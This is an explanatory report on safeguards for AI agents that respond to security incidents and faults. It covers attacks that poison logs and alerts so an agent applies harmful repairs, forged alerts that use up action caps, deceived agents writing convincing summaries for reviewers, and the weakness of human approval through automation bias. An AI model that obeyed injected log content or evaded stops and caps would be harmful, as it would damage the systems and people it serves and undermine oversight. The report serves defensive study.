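AIOpsShield also can't remove a false pattern made of genuine events. When the agent in Pasquini and colleagues' tests ignored a standard prompt injection, its diagnosis and repair still typically addressed the errors the fuzzer had caused. Those errors were real, so no template would hide them. An attacker who sends a thousand failing requests to a payment page might still get an agent to restart the payment service, although they couldn't dictate the repair. It also doesn't help if the attacker can tamper with the agent's tools or write to another source the agent reads.

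### Requiring evidence the attacker can't write

The software can partly guard against false patterns by acting only when a second signal supports the first. The second signal must come from a source the attacker can't write to.

In the earlier cloud example, only 4.5 per cent of alerts were real after an attacker added 1,100 forgeries to 99 real alerts and about 1,000 accidental ones. Suppose the software responds only if it also detects an unfamiliar program running on one of the company's own servers, which happens in 80 per cent of real intrusions and alongside 1 per cent of all other alerts. About 79 real alerts pass this test, along with 10 accidental and 11 forged ones, so 79 per cent of the responses are correct. If the attacker can forge the second signal as well, all 1,100 forgeries pass and the share drops to about 7 per cent.

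Requiring the second signal means the software does not act automatically on the 20 real intrusions that lack it. An intruder who can switch off monitoring on the server can increase that number, so the software should pass such cases to a person instead of treating them as harmless.

Counting signals isn't enough either, because a firewall log, an error tracker and an AI-written incident summary may all repeat the contents of a single web request from an attacker. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) proposes two simple checks on where evidence comes from. The first compares the events that clients sent with the events that arrived, which can reveal tampering in transit but won't catch hostile requests that the system recorded accurately. The second flags any single source behind a very large share of a result, such as 90 per cent of a tool's reported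 failures, but an attacker with many accounts can get around it.

Nguyen's defence lets an agent act only on values from trusted fields. Its evaluation is the closest thing to a direct test of this principle, but it covered only eight scenarios.

C-MADF, the system in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, limits its choice of actions so that it needs evidence before it responds. It learns from past telemetry which events tend to cause which others, and combines this with a predefined list of investigation stages to produce a map of permitted steps. At each stage, it gives any forbidden action among its 18 possible actions a probability of zero. The map has no step that goes straight from a first alert to containing the threat, so the system can't do that.

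Two learned policies then choose among the permitted actions. One earns reward for stopping threats, and the other for opposing disruption that the evidence doesn't justify. If they disagree too much, or if a separate score for the quality of the explanation and evidence is too low, a person decides.

If everything else stays the same, adding a condition like this can only block actions the software would otherwise have taken. It can't increase the number of wrong responses, but it can block correct ones.

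The test used CICIoT2023, a public collection of normal and malicious traffic from internet-connected devices, recorded in a laboratory. C-MADF detected 96.1 per cent of attacks and raised false alarms on 1.8 per cent of harmless records, while three other detectors had false-alarm rates of 8.4 to 11.2 per cent. C-MADF's false-alarm rate rose to 59.4 per cent without the learned causal model and to 21.2 per cent without the cautious policy.

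The reported precision of 99.7 per cent depends heavily on the share of attacks in the test records, which the published rates imply was about 85 per cent. If one record in 10,000 were an attack and the error rates stayed the same, only about 0.5 per cent of alarms would be real. The test measured how well C-MADF labelled records, not how its actions affected a live network. The results tables also give no separate figures for manipulated telemetry.

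C-MADF's design assumes that at least one trustworthy source of telemetry always survives and that the attacker can't tamper with the system itself. Its developers present the results as support for a design principle and don't claim that the system is ready for use.

### Limiting what the software can change

Under least privilege, software gets only the permissions its task requires. An agent that diagnoses faults needs to read logs, but not restart anything. In *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), one agent diagnoses faults with read-only access, a second proposes repairs and a third reviews them. Proposals can use only seven kinds of action, and a separate program checks each proposal's target, effects and conflicts before running it. The agent that proposes repairs gets three attempts to produce a valid proposal. With this design, the operator has to trust the checking program and the list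 of actions, but not the agents.

Checks on proposed commands could have stopped all three harmful repairs in the AIOpsDoom experiments. A list of approved package sources would block the attacker's source, a minimum version for each service would block the downgrade, and a rule against weakening named security settings would block the third repair. None of these checks depends on what the log contains. But they don't test whether an action is warranted, so a valid command to isolate a server would pass even if someone had forged the alert behind it.

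Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, measured how much such restrictions help. They caused five kinds of fault, 100 times each, in a test social network with 30 running components. The table compares four ways of repairing the faults. The third column gives the share of previously healthy services that got worse after the repair.

| Method | System recovered | Healthy services harmed | Actions sent to a person |
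|---|---|---|---|
| Language model acts directly | 64% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Hand-written rule for each fault | 66% | 19.8% | 0% |
| Language model with five permitted actions | 78% | 14.2% | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35% |

Limiting the model to five actions cut the harm by almost half. GuardedAct, the system Cai and colleagues propose, adds a trial run and a decision rule. It tries each action on a simplified copy of the system, which replays the last five minutes of telemetry and simulates the next 60 seconds. This takes about eight seconds per action. GuardedAct then estimates the blast radius B from how much traffic the affected services carry and how long they would be slow or failing, and calculates a score:

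score = 1 − (B / Bmax)(1 − r)

Bmax is the largest blast radius among the actions under consideration, and r is a rating from 0 to 1 of how easily the operator can undo this type of action. GuardedAct runs an action automatically if its score is at least 0.6. A restart has an r of 0.10 because it can't be undone once a program has lost what it held in memory. If the restart's blast radius equals Bmax, it scores 0.10 and GuardedAct refers it to a person. If its blast radius is 40 per cent of Bmax, it scores 0.64 and runs automatically.

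Restoring an earlier configuration has an r of 0.90, so it never scores below 0.90 and always runs automatically. This makes sense for ordinary faults, but it could help an attacker because an older configuration may bring back a security weakness. The trial run measures only speed and errors, so it wouldn't detect a change that exposes customer data without slowing the site. Operators would need a separate security check.

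The study also leaves some doubt about how much the decision rule contributes. People handled 35 per cent of the actions, so they may account for part of the improvement. Lowering the required score from 0.9 to 0.3 raised recovery from 65 to 94 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the reported drop of 14 to 20 percentage points when the rule was removed altogether.

*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a small pilot with at most 20 runs per condition, compared interfaces between an agent and a shared network. Higher-level interfaces made the agent more reliable but did not change the rate of collateral damage, because the network already kept each customer's traffic separate. In the social network that Cai and colleagues used, services depended on one another, so a bad repair could spread. Where systems can work independently, separating them may therefore limit damage more dependably than restricting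 the agent.

### Undoing a change that went wrong

Some systems let the agent make a change and reverse it if things get worse. *STRATUS* (Chen et al., 2025) uses a version of this rule called Transactional No-Regression, which lets the agent try several repairs without leaving behind damage from failed attempts. STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier agents on two benchmarks, both of which used ordinary faults, not attacks.

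*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a similar design for very large networks. The software saves a device's settings before changing them and restores them if the device then fails its health checks. Before acting, it checks whether enough spare equipment is available to cover for the device and whether other work in progress would add to the disruption. Checks like these are meant to prevent failures like the one AWS had in October 2025, when health checks kept removing servers that the service needed.

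Rollback can restore a firewall rule, but it can't recover data that someone copied while the rule was missing. Automatic rollback also works only if the health metric it monitors reflects the harm. If a bad rule blocks a partner company that makes up 0.5 per cent of traffic, the overall error rate may hardly change, and the software will leave the rule in place.

### Capping the number of actions

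*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a 2026 survey, concludes that researchers still need to evaluate policy-as-code (operating rules written for software to enforce), least privilege, risk budgets, small trial releases and rollback. The case for action caps, and for the limits in the next part, rests mostly on engineering judgement. These caps and limits are still worth having because their effects are often easy to calculate.

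If a company lets its software isolate at most 10 of its 5,000 machines in any hour, an hour's mistakes can cut off at most 0.2 per cent of them. Over a day, that could still add up to 240 machines, or 4.8 per cent. If each isolation expires after two hours, no more than 20 machines are cut off at once. The cap applies equally to all machines, though, so those 20 could include every server that handles sign-ins.

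An attacker can also use up the cap to protect a real intrusion. For example, they could forge alerts against ten office PCs at 14:00, causing the software to isolate all ten within a minute, and then break into a database server at 14:02. The software would detect the intrusion but couldn't isolate the server until 15:00, which gives the attacker 58 minutes. That is twice the average time CrowdStrike reports for criminals to move to a second system. Raising the cap to 100 would force the attacker to forge 100 alerts, but would also let them cut off 2 per cent of the company's machines in an hour.

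Tedesco and Aickelin (2008), in *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, warned that a simple cap on alerts can discard important ones and so help an attacker hide. They gave each step of a known attack sequence its own allowance, so that a flood of one kind of alert can't crowd out the others. Alerts outside any known sequence got an allowance for each detection rule. In a test on a recorded flood, each allowance permitted an initial burst of 20 alerts and then two a second, which cut the output from 300,741 alerts to 696. They measured data volume and processing time, but not whether alerts from a real intrusion would have been kept.

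The same approach would work for isolations. Of the ten allowed each hour, the company could allow six for alerts that rest on evidence outsiders can write, and reserve four for alerts with independent corroboration. The forged alerts would use up the first six, but the software could still isolate the database server. The software should also notify the security team when a cap is used up, since ten isolations in a minute are suspicious in themselves.

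A cap on retries stops an agent from looping indefinitely. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a cloud-engineering agent with narrow permissions and a fixed retry limit. In the paper's evaluation, each run ended in either a verified deployment or a logged failure.

### Protected assets, expiry, staged rollout and emergency stops

A protected-asset list names the machines and accounts that the software must never cut off, such as sign-in servers, backups and the administrators who could reverse its actions. The program that carries out an action should first work out exactly what the action affects, then check the list. DenyHosts had a list of addresses it must never block, but Cid's forged entry for "all" bypassed it. An intruder could learn from the list where automatic isolation won't reach them, so it should be short, and alerts about the machines on it should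 go to a person at once.

Automatic expiry limits how long a mistake lasts. It works well for blocked addresses, because a persistent attacker will soon trigger a new block. It is risky for a stolen account, because the thief may wait for the restriction to expire. Restrictions on accounts should instead expire after a step the real owner can complete, such as resetting the password from a known device.

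A staged rollout applies a change to a small part of the system first, then extends it if nothing breaks. This suits new filtering rules and configuration changes, but it is too slow to stop an intruder, since four stages with a 15-minute wait between them take 45 minutes. A staged rollout also needs a reliable health check and, as Google's June 2025 outage showed, has to cover data as well as code.

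An emergency stop has to work even if the agent is doing everything it can to complete its task. Operators can stop the agent more safely by cancelling its permissions at the cloud's management interface, from an account it can't change, than by using a button inside its own program, which may be the part that has failed. The agent must also have no permission to create accounts or keys, because it could use them to keep acting after the stop. Operators should test the stop while their usual dashboard is offline, since Cloudflare's customers lost theirs when they needed it.

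Stopping the agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. Someone has to decide whether to keep the existing blocks, and they need a record of every action and its expiry time to do so.

### Matching the limit to the action

*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) separates choosing the repair that looks best from deciding whether any repair is safe enough to run. Automated systems often combine these decisions. Instead of running a repair, the software can gather more evidence, pass the case to a person or do nothing. The paper rates risk partly by blast radius and reversibility, which are also useful measures for security responses.

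The table applies them to common responses. The two numbers are reversibility scores from Cai and colleagues, and the other ratings are judgements. "Tested on faults" means that researchers measured the limit without an attacker.

| Action | Reversibility | Blast radius | Suitable limit | Basis for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a second proof of identity | Nothing to reverse | One sign-in | Cap on requests per user | Judgement |
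| Block an address | Easy | One person, or hundreds who share the address | Short expiry | Judgement |
| Suspend an account | Easy, if another administrator can sign in | One person, or every program that uses the account | Corroboration and a protected-asset list | Judgement, plus one small test of trusted fields |
| Isolate a machine | The connection returns, but interrupted work may not | The machine and everything that depends on it | Hourly cap with a reserve | Judgement |
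| Add a filtering rule | Easy, but lost requests don't come back | Every request that matches | Staged rollout and expiry | Judgement |
| Restart a service | Poor (0.10) | Its users and dependent services | Trial run on a copy | Tested on faults |
| Restore an old configuration | Good (0.90) | Every machine that uses it | Trial run and a security check | Trial run tested on faults; security check is judgement |
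| Cancel an access key | Needs a new key | Every program that uses the key | A separate key for each service | Judgement |
| Widen access or add an exception | The setting is easy to restore, but copied data is gone | Everything the new access reaches | Approval and expiry | Judgement |
| Delete data | Only from a backup | Everyone who needs the data | No permission to delete | Judgement |

Operators are much more likely to notice a mistakenly blocked address than a mistakenly added exception, because users complain within minutes when they're locked out but don't report access they shouldn't have. An agent that can tighten controls by itself should therefore face stricter limits when it loosens them, even if either change can be reversed with a single command.

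## Does human oversight catch wrong responses?

Several of the technical limits pass difficult cases to a person, and changes that are hard to undo often require human approval. Both safeguards depend on the person noticing when the software is wrong. Results vary widely between tests. Reviewers in one test stopped about one in seven dangerous commands, while analysts in another judged about five in six alarms correctly.

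### What people can add

In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres. Of those surveyed, 18 agreed that detecting and initially analysing possible threats needs a human in the loop, and 14 agreed that people can spot anomalies that automated systems miss. Fourteen said that their tools frequently produce false positives. The survey asked for opinions and didn't measure a false-positive rate, despite the paper's title.

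The interviews give a better reason to involve people. Analysts attributed most false positives to "benign triggers", alarms that are technically correct but have a legitimate explanation. For example, a tool may report an outdated version of Java that the company keeps because an old system needs it. The tool can't take that reason into account unless somebody has recorded it, but an analyst may remember it or ask the system's owner. An analyst can also phone an employee whose account has just signed in from abroad, and an attacker can't fake the employee's answer by planting log entries.

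People can also be held responsible for a decision, apart from any legal duty, but this is less useful if they can't explain what they did. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees of one security operations centre real alarms from that centre. Their decisions were correct in 83 per cent of cases, but they seldom gave a correct justification. The company could therefore find out who had made a decision without learning whether the reasoning was sound. The 83 per cent also combines true and false alarms, so it doesn't measure the share of wrong responses these employees would have stopped.

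Human control can also prevent a correct response. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. A new detection tool found the malware, and Target's team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues say this choice is common because most security teams have learned from false alarms not to trust automated decisions that could disrupt the business.

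### When analysts see the software's verdict

Analysts who can choose how to use a language model mostly ask it to explain things. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 over ten months. About 31 per cent were about computer commands, usually what a command did, and 22 per cent asked for help with writing. Only about 4 per cent asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that the analysts kept the decisions for themselves.

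The model probably had more influence than the 4 per cent figure indicates. When an analyst asked what a command did, the answer often also pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended next steps. The study didn't measure whether the analysts' decisions were right, and the participants were volunteers. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's internal systems, so analysts had to find the evidence before they could ask about it. A response agent instead collects the evidence itself, then shows a person its conclusion.

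In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested what happens when such a conclusion is wrong. Bono works for Microsoft, and the trial used Microsoft's agent, which sorts emails that employees have reported as possible phishing. In the trial, 167 professional analysts from outside the company each judged 25 emails. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and a control group of 52 worked without the agent. A third group received the emails in the agent's order but didn't know that an agent was involved.

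The agent made no mistakes on the test emails, so Bono created some. Each set of 25 included one malicious email with a false "not malicious" verdict and a plausible reason, and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. The table shows how often analysts misjudged each kind of email.

| Email | Wrong with the agent's verdict | Wrong without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent correct | 12% | 18% |
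| Harmless, agent correct | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, agent called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, agent called it harmless | 46% | 17% |

Correct verdicts helped analysts, mainly by stopping them from flagging harmless emails. But when the agent cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict were almost three times as likely to miss the attack. These two differences are statistically significant, and the other two are not.

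For automated response, the harmless emails that the agent called malicious matter most, because they correspond to software proposing action against a legitimate user. Analysts who saw the false verdict corrected it only 46 per cent of the time. Bono argues that they weren't simply approving the agent's malicious verdicts, since the control group did about as badly. That may be true, but the groups were small, and the results are compatible with anything from a 13-point fall in errors to a 25-point rise. For an operator who relies on review, the cause also matters less than the 54 per cent of mistakes that got through.

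The test used only five of these emails, which may have been unusually difficult. Participants earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless one, which gave them an incentive to flag an email when in doubt. Bono chose this scoring because a missed attack usually costs a company more than a false alarm, and many real analysts have the same incentive.

Microsoft's product closes the emails that the agent clears, so analysts never see them. Bono supports this because analysts who do see cleared emails mostly agree with the agent. The value of checking these emails depends on how often the agent is wrong. If the agent misses 20 per cent of malicious emails, analysts who see only the flagged emails catch about 70 per cent of the malicious ones. Checking the cleared emails as well raises this to about 81 per cent. With a nearly perfect agent, the extra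 checks would add almost nothing and take a lot of time, since most reported emails are harmless.

An attacker who can deceive the agent could make analysts less effective with it than without it. If half of all malicious emails fooled the agent, analysts who saw its verdicts on every email would miss about 29 per cent of the attacks, compared with 18 per cent for analysts without the agent. Giving analysts a sample of the cleared emails without the verdicts would be an easy precaution. In the trial, analysts working without the agent caught 83 per cent of the malicious emails that it had supposedly cleared.

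*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, a 2026 interview study of 25 people in security operations, reports that their concern was shifting from false positives to attacks missed through over-reliance on language models. An earlier Microsoft trial with 149 novices found that an AI assistant made them 7 per cent more accurate, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026). Average accuracy can hide over-reliance, because an assistant that is usually right can raise the average even if people catch fewer of its mistakes.

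### How strong is automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected it and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the advice carefully. The evidence was much weaker or absent among experts doing realistic versions of their own work. Bono's result is notable because it comes from professionals doing a familiar task for performance pay.

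*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a pathology experiment in which medical experts judged whether more than 25 per cent of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times, which corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38. The paper puts the rate of automation bias at about 7 per cent, but the rate after wrong advice must have been higher, because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right. Time pressure did not change how often automation bias occurred, but it made the errors larger.

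Selection or training may make people less likely to follow wrong AI responses. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with the general public on an identification task. On easy cases where the AI was wrong, the cadets' odds of following it were about 60 per cent lower than the public's, after adjusting for age, sex, trust in AI and other factors. The comparison can't show whether military training made the difference or whether West Point attracts people who are harder to mislead.

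The effort needed to disagree with an AI also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Many security teams have the same problem. Alahmadi and colleagues point out that some teams judge analysts by how many tickets they close. Approving a request closes it at once, while refusing it usually means starting an investigation.

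### How many requests can one person check?

If an agent sends 300 requests in an eight-hour shift, one reviewer working without breaks has 96 seconds for each. In that time, the reviewer has to understand the proposed change, find out what depends on the machine or account, and look for evidence that the agent didn't supply. If a proper check takes five minutes, the reviewer can complete 96 in a shift. The other 204 requests wait or get only a quick look. Checking all 300 properly would take just over three reviewers working without breaks.

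Requests also don't arrive evenly, so a queue forms even when the reviewer has enough time overall. If requests arrive at random and the time per check varies widely, the average wait before a check begins is

wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ),

where s is the average time per check and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the share of the reviewer's time that checking takes up. With 300 requests a shift and 48 seconds per check, ρ is 0.5 and the average wait is 48 seconds. At 80 seconds per check, the wait is almost seven minutes, and at 90 seconds it is more than 22. Fast approval therefore requires reviewers who spend much of their shift with nothing to approve, which few companies will pay for.

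A busy reviewer is also easy to overload. If each check takes 90 seconds, an attacker who caused just 15 more requests per shift would eventually raise the average wait to over an hour and a half. Reviewers would probably check less carefully, which would shorten the queue but let more mistakes through.

The best data on careless approval come from Claude Code, which asks programmers for permission before it runs certain commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites Anthropic data showing an approval rate of 93 per cent, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a more recent figure of 97 per cent.

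If 97 per cent of requests are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 97 per cent of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research company run an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

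Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, or about 5 per cent. Adding human approval to the automated check would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. If the testers and the automated check had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16. The commands that the software missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

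Anthropic has an interest in these results, because it published them to support making auto mode the default. The testers worked in an environment where a mistake would harm nobody, so a security analyst protecting a real company might be more careful. Reviewing firewall changes also differs from coding. The test covered only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often either method refuses safe ones. Still, 13.6 per cent is a very low rate for commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous.

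These rates greatly reduce the value of waiting for approval. In the earlier dollar example with a fast intruder, waiting was worthwhile for up to about 32 minutes if reviewers stopped 90 per cent of wrong actions. The limit falls to about 16 minutes if they stop 46 per cent, as in the phishing trial, and to less than five minutes if they stop 13.6 per cent.

Too many approval requests can also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have either run Claude Code without permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

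Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were probably about style or priorities, not safety, but they show that the same users do read and refuse some requests. A security team could similarly ask for approval once for "isolate these four servers and reset their keys" instead of for each of the 20 commands involved. The software must then stop and ask again before doing anything outside the approved plan.

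### When a deceived agent writes the summary

Even a reviewer with plenty of time can approve a harmful change if the agent supplied all the evidence. In the AIOpsDoom example, the agent added the web server's real version number to the attacker's false diagnosis. A reviewer who checked the version number would find it correct, but that wouldn't show that the version had caused the errors or that the proposed package source was safe.

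Pasquini and colleagues think such details make a harmful repair more likely to get past a human reviewer. This is a reasonable inference, but their main trials had no human reviewers, so the 90 per cent success rate doesn't measure how often the attack would fool people.

Suppose 5 per cent of an agent's proposals result from deception, and it writes a convincing summary 90 per cent of the time, whether or not it has been deceived. After reading a convincing summary, the reviewer should still put the chance of deception at 5 per cent. The summary may explain the proposal well, but it is not evidence of whether the agent was deceived.

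Now suppose the reviewer makes a separate check that 95 per cent of sound proposals pass and only 10 per cent of deceived ones do. If a proposal passes, the chance of deception falls to

(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6 per cent. For the supposed web server fault, the reviewer could check whether ordinary customers saw the same errors and whether most of the failed requests came from a few addresses. The original log would help too. In the paper's example, the field for a username contains a sentence recommending a package source, which most engineers would find odd.

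The reviewer should be able to reach this evidence without going through the agent. AIOpsShield allows this because it keeps the original log for people. A second agent's summary is also poor evidence if that agent has read the same tainted log, as the attack on Sentry's agent showed.

The order in which people see the evidence may also matter. Singh and colleagues cite research showing that delaying an AI's answer can reduce over-reliance on it, but can also make people rely on it too little. For a serious change, the reviewer could read the alert and the original log and write down a provisional judgement before opening the agent's proposal. Reviewers could manage this for five requests a shift, but it would take too long for 300.

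### Approval before the action

The case for human approval is strongest for changes that nobody can fully undo. Anthropic's own figures show that people review routine commands badly, but it still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

The main objection to human approval is that it restores the delay automation was meant to remove, and a fast intruder may finish during the wait. Resilient Cyber argues instead that approval often isn't a meaningful control, because people approve requests without really reviewing them.

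Both objections are strongest for urgent, frequent actions, such as containing a machine, and weaker for actions that reduce security. A request to widen access or add an exception can usually wait an hour, and the wait rarely helps an intruder. Such requests may also be rare enough to check properly. If there were five a day, checking each for 15 minutes would take an hour and a quarter. Approval therefore suits changes that widen access, turn off a detector, add a package source or restore an old configuration. Repairs during an outage are harder to review because every minute of review extends the outage, so it helps to approve some standard repairs in advance.

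### Acting first, with a person who can reverse it

Microsoft's attack disruption acts first and lets staff reverse its actions afterward, so people spend time only on actions that seem wrong. Suppose the software makes 300 containments in a shift, three of them mistakes, and staff reverse each mistake after 20 minutes. The mistakes block access for an hour in total, while approving all 300 in advance would have taken a reviewer the whole shift. If nobody is working that night and each reversal takes six hours, the total lost access rises to 18 hours.

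Someone also has to notice the mistake. Locked-out employees can report it only if they can reach the help desk without their account. Missed attacks are harder to notice, because automation bias can lead people to overlook problems that an automated system doesn't flag. Finding the cause can take hours, as it did when Microsoft's workflow wrongly blocked access to storage accounts.

Supervision with reversal suits urgent actions that are easy to undo and whose effects people notice quickly, such as isolating an office PC, suspending an ordinary employee's account or signing a user out everywhere. It doesn't suit deletion or any change that exposes data.

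### Limits set in advance, with a later audit

People can also decide beforehand what the software may do, then examine its actions afterwards. The thresholds that Lohn and colleagues favour work this way. The people who set them can take their time, consult the owners of the affected systems, and make one decision instead of 300. Auto mode partly works this way too, since an organisation can add rules for actions the software must never approve, even if a user asks.

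An audit comes too late to prevent harm, but it can find errors that the software makes repeatedly. If 1 per cent of 10,000 actions are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one mistake. If auditors recognise 83 per cent of the mistakes they see, their chance of finding at least one is still about 92 per cent. But if an attacker caused just one of the 10,000 actions, the sample has only a 3 per cent chance of including it. Auditors should therefore examine every action that reduced security and sample only the rest.

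An audit also needs good records, which the agent shouldn't be able to edit. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that keeping the full content of long runs is expensive, and recommends storing identifiers, labels, pointers to the original data, and hashes (short codes that change if the data does). It also describes a system that divides fault diagnosis into four logged stages, so that investigators can find the stage that failed, fix it and rerun the diagnosis from there.

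This arrangement suits frequent actions that do little harm when wrong, such as asking for a second proof of identity, slowing down a sender or blocking an address for ten minutes. One company can use all three arrangements for the same incident. The software could demand a second proof of identity within a preset limit, suspend the account under supervision, and wait for approval before changing anyone's permissions.

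### Testing the reviewers

A company can measure how often its reviewers catch wrong requests by occasionally planting one that the software will never carry out, as Anthropic's test did. The planted requests should include plausible mistakes as well as obvious ones, and reviewers should know that such tests happen but not when. If reviewers refuse 40 of 50 planted requests, their measured rate is 80 per cent, and the true rate is probably between 67 and 89 per cent.

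That would make approval useful for many actions, but it would still fall short of the 90 per cent needed in the earlier example, where only 9 per cent of alerts were real and a wrong action did as much harm as a right one prevented. For that action, the company would need stronger evidence before letting the software request approval.

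## What do laws and official guidance ask for?

The law requires few of the safeguards described so far. In the European Union, the AI Act has binding rules on human oversight, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has one on automated decisions. Security agencies in several countries have published more specific but voluntary advice.

A hospital is a good test of these texts because both late and wrong responses can harm patients. Suppose an EU hospital keeps its patient records in a cloud, and at three in the morning its security software flags an account as compromised and suspends it. If the account belongs to a doctor on the night shift, that doctor can no longer open records, but if it is the service account that the records program uses to reach its database, the whole hospital loses access to them.

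### Human oversight under Article 14

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people doing this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
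- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Software that acts without prior approval could therefore comply if someone supervises it and can intervene. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital with no security staff on duty overnight would find it hard to show that it had met this requirement if the software suspended access during those hours.

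High-risk systems must log events automatically, and the organisations responsible must keep those logs for at least six months. Article 15 requires the systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour, including by poisoning training data or designing inputs to cause mistakes.

None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The Annex III duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026.

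### Does Article 14 cover security software?

Annex III includes safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, which includes cloud computing. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes safety components as systems that directly protect physical infrastructure, or people's health and safety and their property. One example is a fire alarm control system in a cloud computing centre. Under the recital, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count, which suggests that Annex III does not cover software that suspends cloud accounts solely for that purpose.

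The hospital's software is therefore probably outside Article 14, even after December 2027. A court might decide otherwise if it followed only the Act's definition of a safety component and not the recital, which can help interpret the law but can't override its articles. The definition includes parts whose failure endangers people's health or safety, and a wrongly suspended service account could do that.

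The word "solely" could also matter for response agents that repair faults as well as stop intruders. An agent that also manages a data centre's cooling isn't used solely for cybersecurity, so the operator can't rely on the recital's exclusion. The agent must still meet the definition of a safety component to be high-risk.

Security software could also become high-risk through another part of Annex III, which covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour or to make decisions about their employment. A tool that scores sign-ins to catch stolen passwords seems to fit this description poorly, but one that ranks employees by how likely they are to steal data fits much better, especially if managers use the ranking in disciplinary cases.

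### When could GDPR Article 22 apply?

Article 22 already applies, whether or not a system uses AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An ordinary playbook could therefore fall under it. It is uncertain whether the case of the doctor's account meets each part of that test.

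It isn't always clear which step counts as the decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a cloud provider's risk score if the hospital's rule blocks every sign-in that scores above a certain level. It is unclear whether courts will extend the ruling to account security.

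Article 22 also applies only if the decision is solely automated. A suspension without a person's involvement clearly is, and a chance to reverse it later probably doesn't change that. If someone approves the suspension first, it falls outside Article 22 only if the approval is meaningful. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's decisions to deactivate some drivers' accounts were solely automated, because the company hadn't shown that its staff's involvement was more than symbolic. A suspension may therefore still fall under Article 22 if the reviewer approves nearly everything, as people often do.

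The hardest question is whether the effect is significant enough. Under the guidelines, that depends on how much a decision affects someone's circumstances, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes the person from something. A ten-minute lockout that a doctor can clear with a phone call is almost certainly not significant enough. Permanently closing an account that someone needs to earn a living probably is. Locking the doctor out for a whole shift is somewhere in between, and the law sets no limit in hours.

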